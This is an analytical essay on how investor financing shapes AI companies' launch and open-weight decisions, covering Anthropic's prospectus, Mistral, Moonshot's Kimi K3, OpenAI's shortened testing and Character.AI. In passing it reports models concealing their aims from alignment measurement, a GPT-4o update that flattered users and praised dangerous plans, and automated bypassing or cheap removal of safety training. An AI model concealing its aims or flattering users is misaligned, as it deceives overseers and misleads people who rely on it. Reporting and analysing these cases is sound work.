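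Amazon has no reason to want repayment of its remaining Anthropic notes, which can convert into shares. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that at the end of September Anthropic valued the notes at $130.5 billion, or $70.91 for each share they could become, and Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion, or $79.44 a share. Both valuations imply about 1.84 billion shares, so Amazon seems to have paid about $3.40 a share on average. Investors in Anthropic's round of May and June 2026 paid $58.90 a share, adjusted for a later share split.

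The number of shares is apparently settled, so a better quarter makes Amazon's shares worth more without giving it a larger percentage of the company. Anthropic's founders therefore do not face the penalty for good early results that Cornelli and Yosha's convertible creates, and the notes do nothing to discourage window dressing.

The notes do distort Anthropic's accounts. When the company becomes more valuable, it has to record a larger debt to Amazon, and the increase counts as a loss. These charges came to $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, though no cash changed hands. OpenAI's accounts show a similar effect. Its net loss for 2025 was about $40 billion larger than its operating loss, and Cape Fear Advisors attribute the gap to revalued convertibles and preferred stock. A very large reported loss is therefore poor evidence that an AI company urgently needs cash.

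Amazon values its preferred stock in Anthropic differently, at the price of Anthropic's most recent round. In the first quarter it recorded $12.3 billion of gains on private investments, mainly from this stock, and *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a further $50.5 billion from the second quarter. A launch that excites customers does not change the stock's recorded value until Anthropic sells shares at a new price. Amazon therefore has an interest in frequent rounds at rising prices, which increase its reported profits, but its shares give it almost no votes to press for them.

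Other AI companies have issued far smaller notes. In February 2024 Microsoft invested €15 million in Mistral, a French developer, that would convert into shares at Mistral's next round. Mistral raised €600 million four months later, so Microsoft's money can have had little financial influence, although the same agreement brought Mistral's models to Microsoft's cloud customers. Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, sold shares at a $1 billion valuation in October 2022, two months after releasing the model and its weights. In 2023 it issued convertible notes instead. These postpone a new valuation, so they suit a company that fears having to sell shares at a lower one. Neither financing can have funded the release of Stable Diffusion, which came before both, though the founders may have hoped that the release would attract investors.

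### What Anthropic tells its future shareholders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with profit. According to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. Directors who held back a profitable model could cite this duty if shareholders complained, but the duty does not specify when they should hold one back.

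Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, read the prospectus closely and is doubtful. In his reading, Anthropic will slow the development of frontier models only if the rest of the industry does too. He also thinks the company plays down its willingness to give up money for safety. The core of its business plan, he writes, is to use AI to speed up the building of better AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. This is the competitive pressure that the racing models describe, and it would apply even to a company with no outside investors.

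Anthropic describes the harm that could result more frankly in the prospectus. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company concedes that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have already got around them. It also warns that it may become less able to measure whether its models are aligned, because the models have become better at concealing their aims. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, cites Anthropic's warning that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, outsiders would bear most of the loss, and neither the share price nor an insurance premium would fully reflect it.

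These warnings also protect the company legally, because a company that has told buyers about a danger is harder to sue if it occurs. Ninety pages of risks therefore do not by themselves show that a company is cautious. But they do mean that investors cannot claim they were never told.

### Launches and valuations

Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026. OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to $300 billion in March 2025 and $852 billion in March 2026. If launches drive these increases, funding rounds should tend to follow launches, and at first sight they do.

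| Round announced | Valuation | A prominent launch shortly before | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2, 2024 | $157 billion | o1-preview | 20 |
| Anthropic, March 3, 2025 | $61.5 billion | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7 |
| OpenAI, March 31, 2025 | $300 billion | New image generation in ChatGPT | 6 |
| Anthropic, September 2, 2025 | $183 billion | Claude Opus 4.1 | 28 |
| Anthropic, February 12, 2026 | $380 billion | Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 |

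Three of the five rounds came within a week of a launch. If each company had a prominent launch every six weeks, at times unrelated to its fundraising, this would happen only about 4% of the time. But image generation, counted here as a launch, was a new feature of an existing product, and counting such features consistently would add many more launches. With a launch every three weeks, the chance rises to about 21%. The result depends almost entirely on what counts as a launch, and five rounds are too few to show whether the timing was a coincidence.

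The order of events can also be misleading. Companies and investors usually agree on a price some time before they announce it, so a launch one week before the announcement may have come after the negotiations. The company might have timed the announcement to follow the launch, which would change only the publicity.

Revenue growth explains the increases in valuation at least as well. *Anthropic IPO Preview* calculates that Anthropic's stated annualized revenue rose about 47-fold in roughly sixteen months. Its valuation rose less than 16-fold over about the same period, so investors paid less per dollar of sales at the end than at the beginning. Anthropic had to release its models to earn that revenue, but a valuation that follows sales rewards models people keep paying for, and a launch that goes badly wrong could lose customers.

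Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model is a rough test of whether investors punish companies for restricting a release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos, then its most powerful model, only to a limited group of partners, because of the risk that others would misuse it for cyberattacks. *Google to invest up to $40B in Anthropic in cash and compute* notes that Google announced its investment the same month, but Zinner dates Google's agreement to March, which makes the timing weaker evidence. The May funding round is stronger evidence, because its investors knew about the restriction and still valued Anthropic at about $900 billion before their investment, some 2.4 times the February figure. They may even have taken the restriction as proof of how capable the model was, in which case they rewarded Anthropic for building a dangerous model as well as for restricting it.

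Anthropic's planned listing would raise its share price again. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, the company offers 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. The price is 19% to 32% above that of the May round, and the sale would bring in $56 billion to $63 billion. Google may buy up to $10 billion of nonvoting stock at the listing price. Any purchase would reduce Google's $20 billion facility by the same amount, so that part of the money would no longer depend on revenue.

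Younger companies have fewer sales for investors to look at, so a launch may influence them more. TypeSafe AI announced an $870 million round at a $7.5 billion valuation weeks after its first launch. The company may have launched in order to raise money, but the timing fits equally well with investors having agreed to the deal before the launch and the company waiting to announce it.

Some startups, including Baseten, which runs AI models for other companies, also sell shares at two prices in a single round. Suppose a startup has 100 million shares, and an investor buys $50 million of new ones at $5 and another $50 million at $10. The company can advertise the $10 price, which values its existing shares at $1 billion. But the investor paid $100 million for 15 million shares, an average of $6.67 each, which values the existing shares at $667 million. Like extra protection for new investors,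 a second price can produce an impressive step-up in valuation without an early launch.

### Companies funded before they had a product

Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, raised $1 billion that September at a reported valuation of $5 billion. By April 2025 investors had reportedly valued it at $32 billion, though it had released nothing. Its founders had said they would sell no product before building a safe superintelligence, and that this would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in July 2025, about three months before it released its first product.

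These cases show that venture investors don't always demand a launch before they will pay a higher price, but that is little help to an ordinary founder. Investors could judge Sutskever and Murati on their record of leading the work behind some of the best-known AI systems. Kestrel's founders have no such record, so a public launch may be the only evidence they can offer.

Safe Superintelligence has no product and therefore no users to count, so investors deciding whether to pay more must rely on its founders and whatever research results they see in private. This removes the temptation to release an untested chat service to the public before a funding round. But it could tempt the company to rush toward a striking research result and spend less time on safety research, which outsiders would have almost no way of noticing.

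### How much remains undisclosed

Anthropic's prospectus has 33 exhibits, including its financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google. They are the most detailed public record of how an AI developer finances itself, but Anthropic has redacted much of the information that matters for incentives. According to Rijo, the redactions include the revenue targets tied to Google's investment, the units of capacity tied to Amazon's, and several conversion prices. US securities rules let a company redact information that is not material to investors and that the company treats as private.

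Readers can therefore see that Google's money depends on revenue, but not how much revenue. If the target is just above Anthropic's sales, even a week's delay to a launch could matter, whereas a target far below them would have no effect. The redacted text could also include a safety condition, but that seems unlikely for the large facilities, because Anthropic describes their triggers elsewhere in the prospectus and would have had good reason to mention such a condition there.

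Much less is public about the other companies' terms. OpenAI's conditions are known mainly from press reports and its investors' announcements, and little is public about TypeSafe AI and Baseten beyond the headline figures. Even for Anthropic, the two sides of a deal often disclose different things. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' own filings and found that both sides named only four of the 18 relationships it identified. Among the rest was a commitment of about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, which Akamai reported but Anthropic's prospectus did not name.

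Investors can also set conditions without writing them into a contract. For example, an investor might tell a founder over dinner that they would like to see a launch before the next round, and this condition would not appear in any filing.

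## Documented decisions to publish model weights

Private pressure from investors might still be visible in what companies release. For each release, this section covers its date, the date of the nearest financing round, the safety steps the developer took or skipped, the reason it gave at the time, and any direct evidence tying the choice to investors, such as a memo to investors or a founder's own account. As with OpenAI's and Anthropic's launches, the timing of a release shortly before a round does not by itself show that investors influenced it.

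| Weights published | Date | Nearest financing event | Time from publication to financing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion (Stability AI) | August 22, 2022 | $101 million round | 8 weeks |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (Runway) | October 20, 2022 | $50 million round | About 7 weeks |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | July 18, 2023 | None; Meta is a listed company | |
| Mistral 7B | September 27, 2023 | €385 million round | 11 weeks |
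| Mixtral 8x7B (Mistral) | December 8, 2023 | The same round | 3 days |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | January 20, 2025 | None; a hedge fund paid | |
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu), M2.1 (MiniMax) | Late December 2025 | Hong Kong listings | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 27, 2026 | $3.5 billion round | 2 days |

Every venture-backed company in the table raised money within three months of publishing its weights. The table probably overstates how often startups that publish weights raise money, because those that failed to find investors would be less well known and so less likely to be included.

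### Whether publishing weights adds risk

An open release is risky only if it makes harm to outsiders more likely, and some people think openness makes it less likely. NVIDIA's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 24, 2026) makes this case. The 25 companies and organizations that first signed it concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can find and repair flaws in an open model, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure.

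Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and opposes a ban, but doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain if customers came to distrust open ones, but this doesn't refute the point about biology.

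*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) recommends judging an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models and ordinary tools. This risk will vary by type of harm. For example, a company can use an open model to find and fix security holes in its own software before an attacker gets in, but someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image gets no comparable protection from having the same image generator.

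### Stability AI and Runway

Stability AI published Stable Diffusion after a short period in which only researchers had access. The software came with a filter for unwanted images that users could switch off, and a licence that prohibited various harmful uses. Stability presented the release as a way to give everyone access to image generation, and its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, said users were responsible for behaving ethically and legally. OpenAI's competing image generator, DALL-E 2, was still a hosted service with a waiting list.

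Stability announced its $101 million round eight weeks later. The model's popularity must have helped, but there is no public evidence that investors asked for open weights or that Mostaque published them to attract investors.

Two companies disagreed about whether to publish the next version. Runway, a startup that makes video software, had helped create the original model with academics in Munich, while Stability had supplied computing power. On October 20, three days after Stability announced its funding, Runway published version 1.5. Stability asked Hugging Face to take the model down, calling the release a leak of intellectual property, and then withdrew the request. Daniel Jeffries, Stability's chief information officer, wrote that Stability had been holding the version back because regulators and the public wanted stronger safeguards, especially against sexual images of children. Representative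 Anna Eshoo had complained to White House officials about the first release a month earlier.

Stability had just secured its money and wanted to wait, while Runway was about seven weeks from announcing a round and published the weights. This is consistent with the idea that an approaching round encourages risky releases, but each company also had another reason to act as it did. Stability had taken most of the criticism for the first release, which gave it reason to be cautious. Runway's researchers had helped to invent the model, but the public gave Stability the credit. Runway may have wanted that credit to impress investors, but it would also have helped to attract customers and recruits.

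The harm Jeffries described did occur. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces child sexual abuse material, reported in October 2023 that it had examined 11,108 AI-generated images from a single dark-web forum and judged 2,978 of them illegal. It noted that offenders could download everything they needed and work offline, where no company could detect them. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory wrote that version 1.5 was still the most popular model for making explicit images, and recommended that sites stop distributing versions without added safeguards.

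Stability removed most sexual images from the training data for version 2.0, which it released in November 2022, but people who wanted such images could keep using the older version. Runway deleted its copy of version 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other people's copies stayed online. This release has the clearest record of external harm of any in the table, and a hosted service would probably have prevented some of that harm.

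### Mistral's promise to its investors

Mistral provides the best direct evidence of a link between fundraising and open weights. Its founders, two of whom had worked on Meta's Llama models, wrote a memo for investors before they had built anything, and the news site Sifted published it in June 2023. They criticized the closed approach of the leading American companies and promised openly available models, but planned to earn money by licensing others. Investors put €105 million into the company when it was a few weeks old.

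The memo shows that Mistral included openness in its pitch to investors, but not that investors demanded it. The founders may have wanted to publish their models anyway and looked for investors who agreed. Either way, once investors had funded that plan, dropping it before releasing the first model would have meant breaking a promise to them.

Mistral kept the promise in September 2023 by posting a public download link for Mistral 7B, a small language model. The company argued that development by an open community was the best way to fight censorship and bias. It also said that the version tuned to follow instructions had no moderation mechanism and that it hoped to work with users on guardrails, which left much of the safety work until after release. Mistral 7B was much weaker than the best closed models of the time, so the added risk from releasing it was probably small.

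Mistral posted a second link, to the more capable Mixtral 8x7B, three days before announcing a €385 million round led by Andreessen Horowitz. Bloomberg had reported several days before the release that the round was close to complete, so despite the timing, the release was probably not designed to secure the money. Mixtral may have helped to justify the price to everyone else, but it can hardly have determined what the investors agreed to pay unless they had seen the model in private, which would not have required publishing the weights.

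On the day it announced the round, Mistral opened a paid service whose best model, Mistral-medium, was closed. Its next leading model, Mistral Large, was closed too. Some admirers saw this as a betrayal, although the memo had told investors to expect a mixture of open and closed models. But in December 2025, three months after raising €1.7 billion, Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 3 under a permissive licence.

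### Kimi K3

Moonshot, a Beijing startup founded in 2023, launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16, 2026, and promised to publish the weights by July 27. British and American government testers at UK AISI and CAISI examined the model between those dates. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The testers compared K3's ability to carry out such attacks with that of the leading American models and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open model for this purpose.

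| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, on average | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Score on exploiting 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws through which the model could run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41, on average |

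K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real company should be harder to break into. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an attacker using the public versions of those models would get less help than the testers did.

Moonshot published the weights on schedule, four days after the testers' report. That gave both attackers and defenders a somewhat better free tool than they had before. The eleven days of hosted access let outsiders run a useful test, but Moonshot had already announced the date for publishing the weights, so it would have had to break a public promise to act on a bad result.

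Publishing the weights may not have raised the price of Moonshot's shares. On July 22, *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company was about to close a round at $31.5 billion and would then seek another at up to $50 billion. A week later, *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars, reported that Moonshot had raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of US$35 billion. Subtracting the new money gives $31.5 billion again. If the earlier figure also excluded new money, the share price did not change when the weights came out. The target for the next round was still $50 billion.

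Investors knew that the weights were coming and may have paid more because of it. They wanted more shares than Moonshot had planned to sell when it set out to raise $1 billion to $2 billion. But the hosted launch alone could explain their enthusiasm. The second report puts Moonshot's annualized revenue at $300 million in June and cites a person who said that daily sales had grown at least sixfold since K3's launch. For nearly all of that time, K3 was available only from Moonshot. A valuation of $35 billion is about 117 times the June revenue, but only about 19 times a figure six times as large.

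According to Interconnected, a technology blog, Moonshot's first model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones. Publication made Moonshot known abroad, and it lets other companies run the model when Moonshot runs short of computing power, as it did after the launch, when it had to stop accepting new subscribers. These reasons mainly concern customers. The blog adds that openness helped Moonshot grow quickly to the extent that fame attracts investors, which is a reasonable guess but not evidence of the founders' motives. Moonshot raised more than $1 billion in February 2024, when its models were closed, so investors had not insisted on openness at that point. It switched to open models after DeepSeek succeeded with one in 2025, so it may have been copying a rival.

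K3's licence suggests that Moonshot did not want to give everything away. Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) explains that a business hosting models for others needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have had revenue above $20 million in any twelve months. The previous generation's licence had only required large users to display the model's name. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reports that Moonshot was discussing revenue-sharing deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The new clause protects Moonshot's income but does nothing for safety, because a criminal running K3 privately would ignore it. The model's size, 1.56 terabytes, is a bigger obstacle to misuse because few people own computers that can run it.

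### Other Chinese developers

Zhipu and MiniMax each published an open model in December, shortly before their Hong Kong listings. Both had been publishing models throughout the previous year, so the December releases were not unusual, and the listings were already far advanced. Zhipu kept publishing open models after it listed, which is some evidence that the listing was not its main reason for doing so. Five months later, its GLM-5.2 was the leading open model for cyberattacks.

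MiniMax published its M2 model under a permissive licence in October 2025, but BestHub, a site for developers, reports that the licence for the later M2.7 bars commercial use without written permission. The restriction covers paid products and any deployment of a modified version. As with K3, people can still download the weights, so the change affects who earns money from the model more than who can misuse it.

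DeepSeek provides a comparison with venture-backed startups because it had no venture investors for its first few years. High-Flyer, a hedge fund also run by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for DeepSeek's research. Liang told the Chinese publication 36Kr in 2024 that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money, that its problem was a shortage of advanced chips, and that publishing models was more a matter of culture than of commerce. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model, under a licence that permits almost any use. Researchers at Cisco then tested R1 with 50 harmful requests, using an automated method to bypass its safeguards, and it blocked none of them.

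DeepSeek had no outside investors and no upcoming funding round when it published a capable model with very weak safeguards, so the terms of a venture contract were not the reason. Its later releases are less useful for comparison. China Money Network reports a valuation of around $74 billion for DeepSeek in September 2026, which suggests that outside investors had by then bought shares or were negotiating to do so.

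### Meta and the closed American laboratories

Meta paid for its models out of its advertising profits. In February 2023 it offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had leaked them to the public. In July it published Llama 2 for commercial use, after training the chat version to refuse harmful requests and employing people to try to break it. A few months later, Gade and colleagues (2023) reported in *BadLlama* that they had removed the safety training from one version for less than $200, which limits how much careful testing before publication can help.

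Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2024 that Meta could publish its models without hurting its business because it did not make its money by selling access to them. OpenAI and Anthropic do rely on selling access, and they have kept their leading models closed while raising more money than any other startups. OpenAI published two smaller models in August 2025, after delaying them for extra safety tests. Sam Altman explained the delay by saying that weights cannot be taken back once they are out.

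Some companies with venture investors publish model weights and others do not, and the same is true of companies without venture investors. Venture financing could still make publication more likely, but there are too few companies, and they differ too much in country, size and business model, to estimate the effect reliably.

### The argument that venture money favors closed models

One might expect investors to oppose publishing model weights, because they need the company to have something to sell. John Luttig, a partner at the venture firm Founders Fund, made this argument in 2024. Investing 101's *The Tail That Wags The Dog* quotes his prediction that open-source AI would become "a financial drain for model builders", as well as a worse product and a danger to national security. He expected companies that began by giving models away to end up charging for them, as many open-source software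 companies had. Luttig acknowledged that Founders Fund had invested in OpenAI.

Publishing weights can still increase revenue for an unknown company. Suppose Kestrel would earn $10 million a year from a closed model. If it publishes the weights, ten times as many people use the model, but 70% of that use is on other companies' computers, so Kestrel earns $30 million. A few years later, Kestrel is well known and would earn $200 million from a new closed model. Publishing that model's weights would increase its use by only half, and Kestrel would again lose 70% of the business, so its revenue would fall to $90 million. Investors who care only about revenue should therefore want Kestrel to publish the weights of the first model but not the second.

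Mistral's paid models and the new licences at Moonshot and MiniMax roughly fit this pattern, though Mistral Large 3 does not. The paid memberships that Stability introduced for commercial users in December 2023 also roughly fit, although Stability was short of money by then and may have had little choice.

The pattern is not limited to venture-backed companies. Alibaba, a large listed company, kept its Qwen 3.6-Plus model closed, according to BestHub. Exploring ChatGPT (2026), a newsletter, cites a Reuters report that Alibaba was preparing to ask big commercial users of its next Qwen model for a share of their revenue. Training costs have risen for all developers, and companies that use their own money also want to recover it.

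The incentive to publish therefore seems strongest for a young company that needs attention. Its models are usually weaker than the leaders', which limits the harm they can do, though Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows that a small company's model can still do a lot of damage. As a company catches up with the leaders, publishing its models becomes more dangerous and less profitable. Investors' interest in keeping the best models closed could then unintentionally protect the public. This protection may not be reliable, because Moonshot published its best model, K3, and found another way to charge for it.

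### Investors on both sides

Investors publicly disagree about open weights, and their opinions often match their holdings. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, has warned that leading open models endanger national security. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz defends them. His firm also has a stake in OpenAI, but Investing 101 lists larger interests in companies that benefit from open models, including Mistral and the data company Databricks. Josh Wolfe, another venture investor, said people's views on the issue depend on "where you sit on the cap table", the list of a company's shareholders.

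Suppose one fund has $900 million in a closed laboratory and $100 million in startups that build products on other companies' models. If a good free model lowers the value of the laboratory by 10% and raises the value of the startups by 30%, the fund loses $60 million. A second fund with the two amounts reversed gains $260 million. Each fund could decide whether to support the release of such models on financial grounds alone, without forming an opinion about safety.

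Investors' beliefs about openness can also come before their investments. *After pouring billions into AI, venture capital faces a reckoning* (Schwartz and Garfinkle, 2025) quotes Aaron Jacobson of the venture firm NEA as saying that OpenAI's closed approach was one reason NEA decided not to invest. Jacobson said this the week DeepSeek's success made the decision look wise, so his explanation may be partly hindsight. That same week, Joshua Kushner, whose firm Thrive Capital had invested in OpenAI, criticized American technologists for supporting a Chinese model.

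Funds that hold shares in the leading laboratories have so far been in less danger than some people feared. Axios suggested in early 2025 that DeepSeek could be an "extinction-level event" for those funds, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since increased their revenue enormously. The funds could still be disappointed even if neither company fails, because they paid prices based on the assumption that the laboratories will stay dominant.

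Three of the first 25 signatories of the July 2026 letter were startup investors: Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital and Y Combinator. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy, lists more than 270 companies and organizations, including the venture firm General Catalyst as well as Amazon, Google and OpenAI. The signatories ask the government not to restrict open models but do not promise to publish any. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google still depend on selling access to closed models. The letter is therefore weak evidence that investors push their own companies to publish. A venture firm can want open models for its other startups to use and still tell the one model developer it owns to keep its weights private.

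Anthropic was the only leading laboratory that declined to sign the open-weights letter. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) describes Amazon, which did sign, as Anthropic's largest investor. Amazon's signature did not change Anthropic's position.

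## Documented decisions to launch quickly or hold back

Anthropic refused to sign that letter. Like OpenAI and Google, it sells its leading models only as hosted services. The important facts about each launch below are what the company knew beforehand, what testing it cut short, who wanted the launch date and what happened afterwards.

| Decision | Date | Nearest known financing | Likeliest main reason |
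|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps Claude private | 2022 | $580 million round, April 2022 | Founders' beliefs |
| Character.AI opens to the public | September 2022 | $150 million round, 6 months later | Founders' beliefs |
| OpenAI launches ChatGPT | November 30, 2022 | Microsoft's investment, 8 weeks later | Rivalry |
| Google opens Bard | March 21, 2023 | None; Google's parent is a listed company | Rivalry |
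| OpenAI launches GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | $6.6 billion round, 20 weeks later | Rivalry |
| OpenAI launches o3 | April 16, 2025 | $40 billion round, 16 days earlier | Rivalry |
| xAI adds photo editing to Grok | Late December 2025 | $20 billion round, about 2 weeks later | Founder's beliefs |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos | April 2026 | $65 billion round, the next month | Founders' beliefs |
| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 | June 2026 | $122 billion round, about 3 months earlier | Government action |
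| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | September 28, 2026 | The same round, 6 months earlier | Customers' need for reliability |

The entries in the last column are judgments, and some are close calls. Financing does not appear there, though it may have contributed to several of the decisions. Outsiders can see a rival's launch date much more easily than an investor's advice, so the evidence is biased toward rivalry as an explanation.

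The sample has a more serious bias because harmful launches end up in newspapers and courts, while a company can delay an unannounced model without the public finding out. When a delay becomes public, it is often because the company announced it and wants the credit. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) called the GPT-6.1 decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons. Such cases are rare in the public record, but nobody outside the companies knows how many go unreported.

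### ChatGPT

In mid-November 2022, OpenAI's managers told staff to turn an existing language model into a public chatbot, which they did in 13 days. The New York Times, which reported this a few months later, wrote that the managers feared a rival would release a chatbot before OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, was ready.

OpenAI knew a good deal about ChatGPT's faults before launching it. Outside developers had been using closely related models for months, and OpenAI acknowledged in the launch announcement that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but false answers and followed harmful requests. There is no public evidence that OpenAI cancelled a planned safety test to meet the launch date. It spent about six months testing GPT-4, a bigger technical advance than ChatGPT, before releasing it in March 2023.

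OpenAI's directors did not set the launch date. Helen Toner, who was on the board at the time, testified in 2026 that the board learned of the launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. Tasha McCauley, another former director, similarly testified that Altman had not told the board about the decision, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Both testified in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI developer and accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. A jury rejected the suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

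Their testimony makes it unlikely that investors pressed for the launch through the board, which did not know about it. Microsoft, the largest investor, could still have pressed Altman directly. By October 2022, the press had reported talks about a further Microsoft investment, so the launch did not start them, though ChatGPT's success may have improved the terms.

ChatGPT's launch probably had its largest effect on other companies. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and Google's managers declared a "code red".

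### Shortened testing at OpenAI

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into one week. Staff had received invitations to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release, and one employee said the company had basically failed at the process. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged the launch was stressful for its teams. Jan Leike, who had led work on controlling future AI systems, had resigned in May and written that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

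OpenAI launched GPT-4o a day before Google's annual developer conference. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, allege in a California lawsuit that Altman moved the launch forward to beat Google. They also link the decision to investors, alleging that the launch helped raise OpenAI's valuation from $86 billion to $300 billion. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. The launch date is consistent with the claim about Google, but the valuation claim is weak evidence of motive because the rise took about a year, during which OpenAI launched several other products and its revenue grew quickly.

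Testing periods seem to have shortened further in 2025. The Financial Times, which spoke to eight people familiar with the process, reported that some testers had less than a week to examine the reasoning model o3, while GPT-4's testers had up to six months. These people blamed competition for the shorter testing. A need to impress investors is a poor explanation, because OpenAI had announced its $40 billion round two weeks before it launched o3, and the later installments depended on its legal structure.

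OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the work more efficient. When it revised its safety policy that same month, it described a growing set of automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases, alongside slower examinations by experts. If software can do in three days what used to take people six weeks, a shorter schedule doesn't necessarily mean less testing. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities had been discovered only after two months. Automated tests are good at checking for known problems but may miss those that take a tester months to discover.

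In the revised policy, OpenAI also said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. Fortune (2025) reported that critics included Max Tegmark, who heads a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. The clause is the clearest written evidence that rivalry can lower a developer's safety standards, because OpenAI wrote it into its own rules. The policy has no known clause that allows weaker safeguards when money is short, but a company would be unlikely to put one in writing.

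In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Musk's case against the company, arguing that its planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners on safety. Their inside knowledge gives their opinion some weight, but they were predicting the effect of incentives rather than describing a particular launch.

OpenAI has given the best account of a warning that it overrode. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that it praised foolish and dangerous plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It then explained that some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but that it had gone ahead because the users who tried the update liked it. It described this decision as "the wrong call". Customer demand explains the mistake best. Popularity with users also improves the figures that investors see, so a company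 could make the same mistake to please users or investors.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman, the chief executive, had once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal board that reviewed models for safety before release. Asked whether she thought he had been telling the truth, she said no, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. But her main complaint was that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Her testimony is evidence that Altman wanted to skip a review, but it does not establish why.

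### Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas helped build a chatbot called LaMDA at Google and pressed the company to let the public use it. Google refused, saying the chatbot did not meet its standards for safety and fairness, according to The Wall Street Journal. The two engineers left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play invented or famous characters.

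Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, co-wrote a 2022 paper on LaMDA that warned about people treating a humanlike chatbot as if it were a person. Character.AI opened to the public that September, and in March 2023 it raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz. Shazeer told the venture firm in an interview that he had wanted to get the product to customers as quickly as possible and let them work out what it was good for. He said large companies worried too much about their brands to launch anything fun.

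Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, alleging that the company had released a product it knew was dangerous to children. Other families filed similar suits. A federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed in May 2025, but Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with several families, so no court decided what the founders had known.

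Character.AI's investors had already been paid by the time Garcia sued. In August 2024, about eleven weeks before the first of these lawsuits, Google agreed to pay a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders. The investors reportedly received about two and a half times the 2023 share price. Broughman and Wansley warned about this pattern, in which harm comes to light only after the investors have sold.

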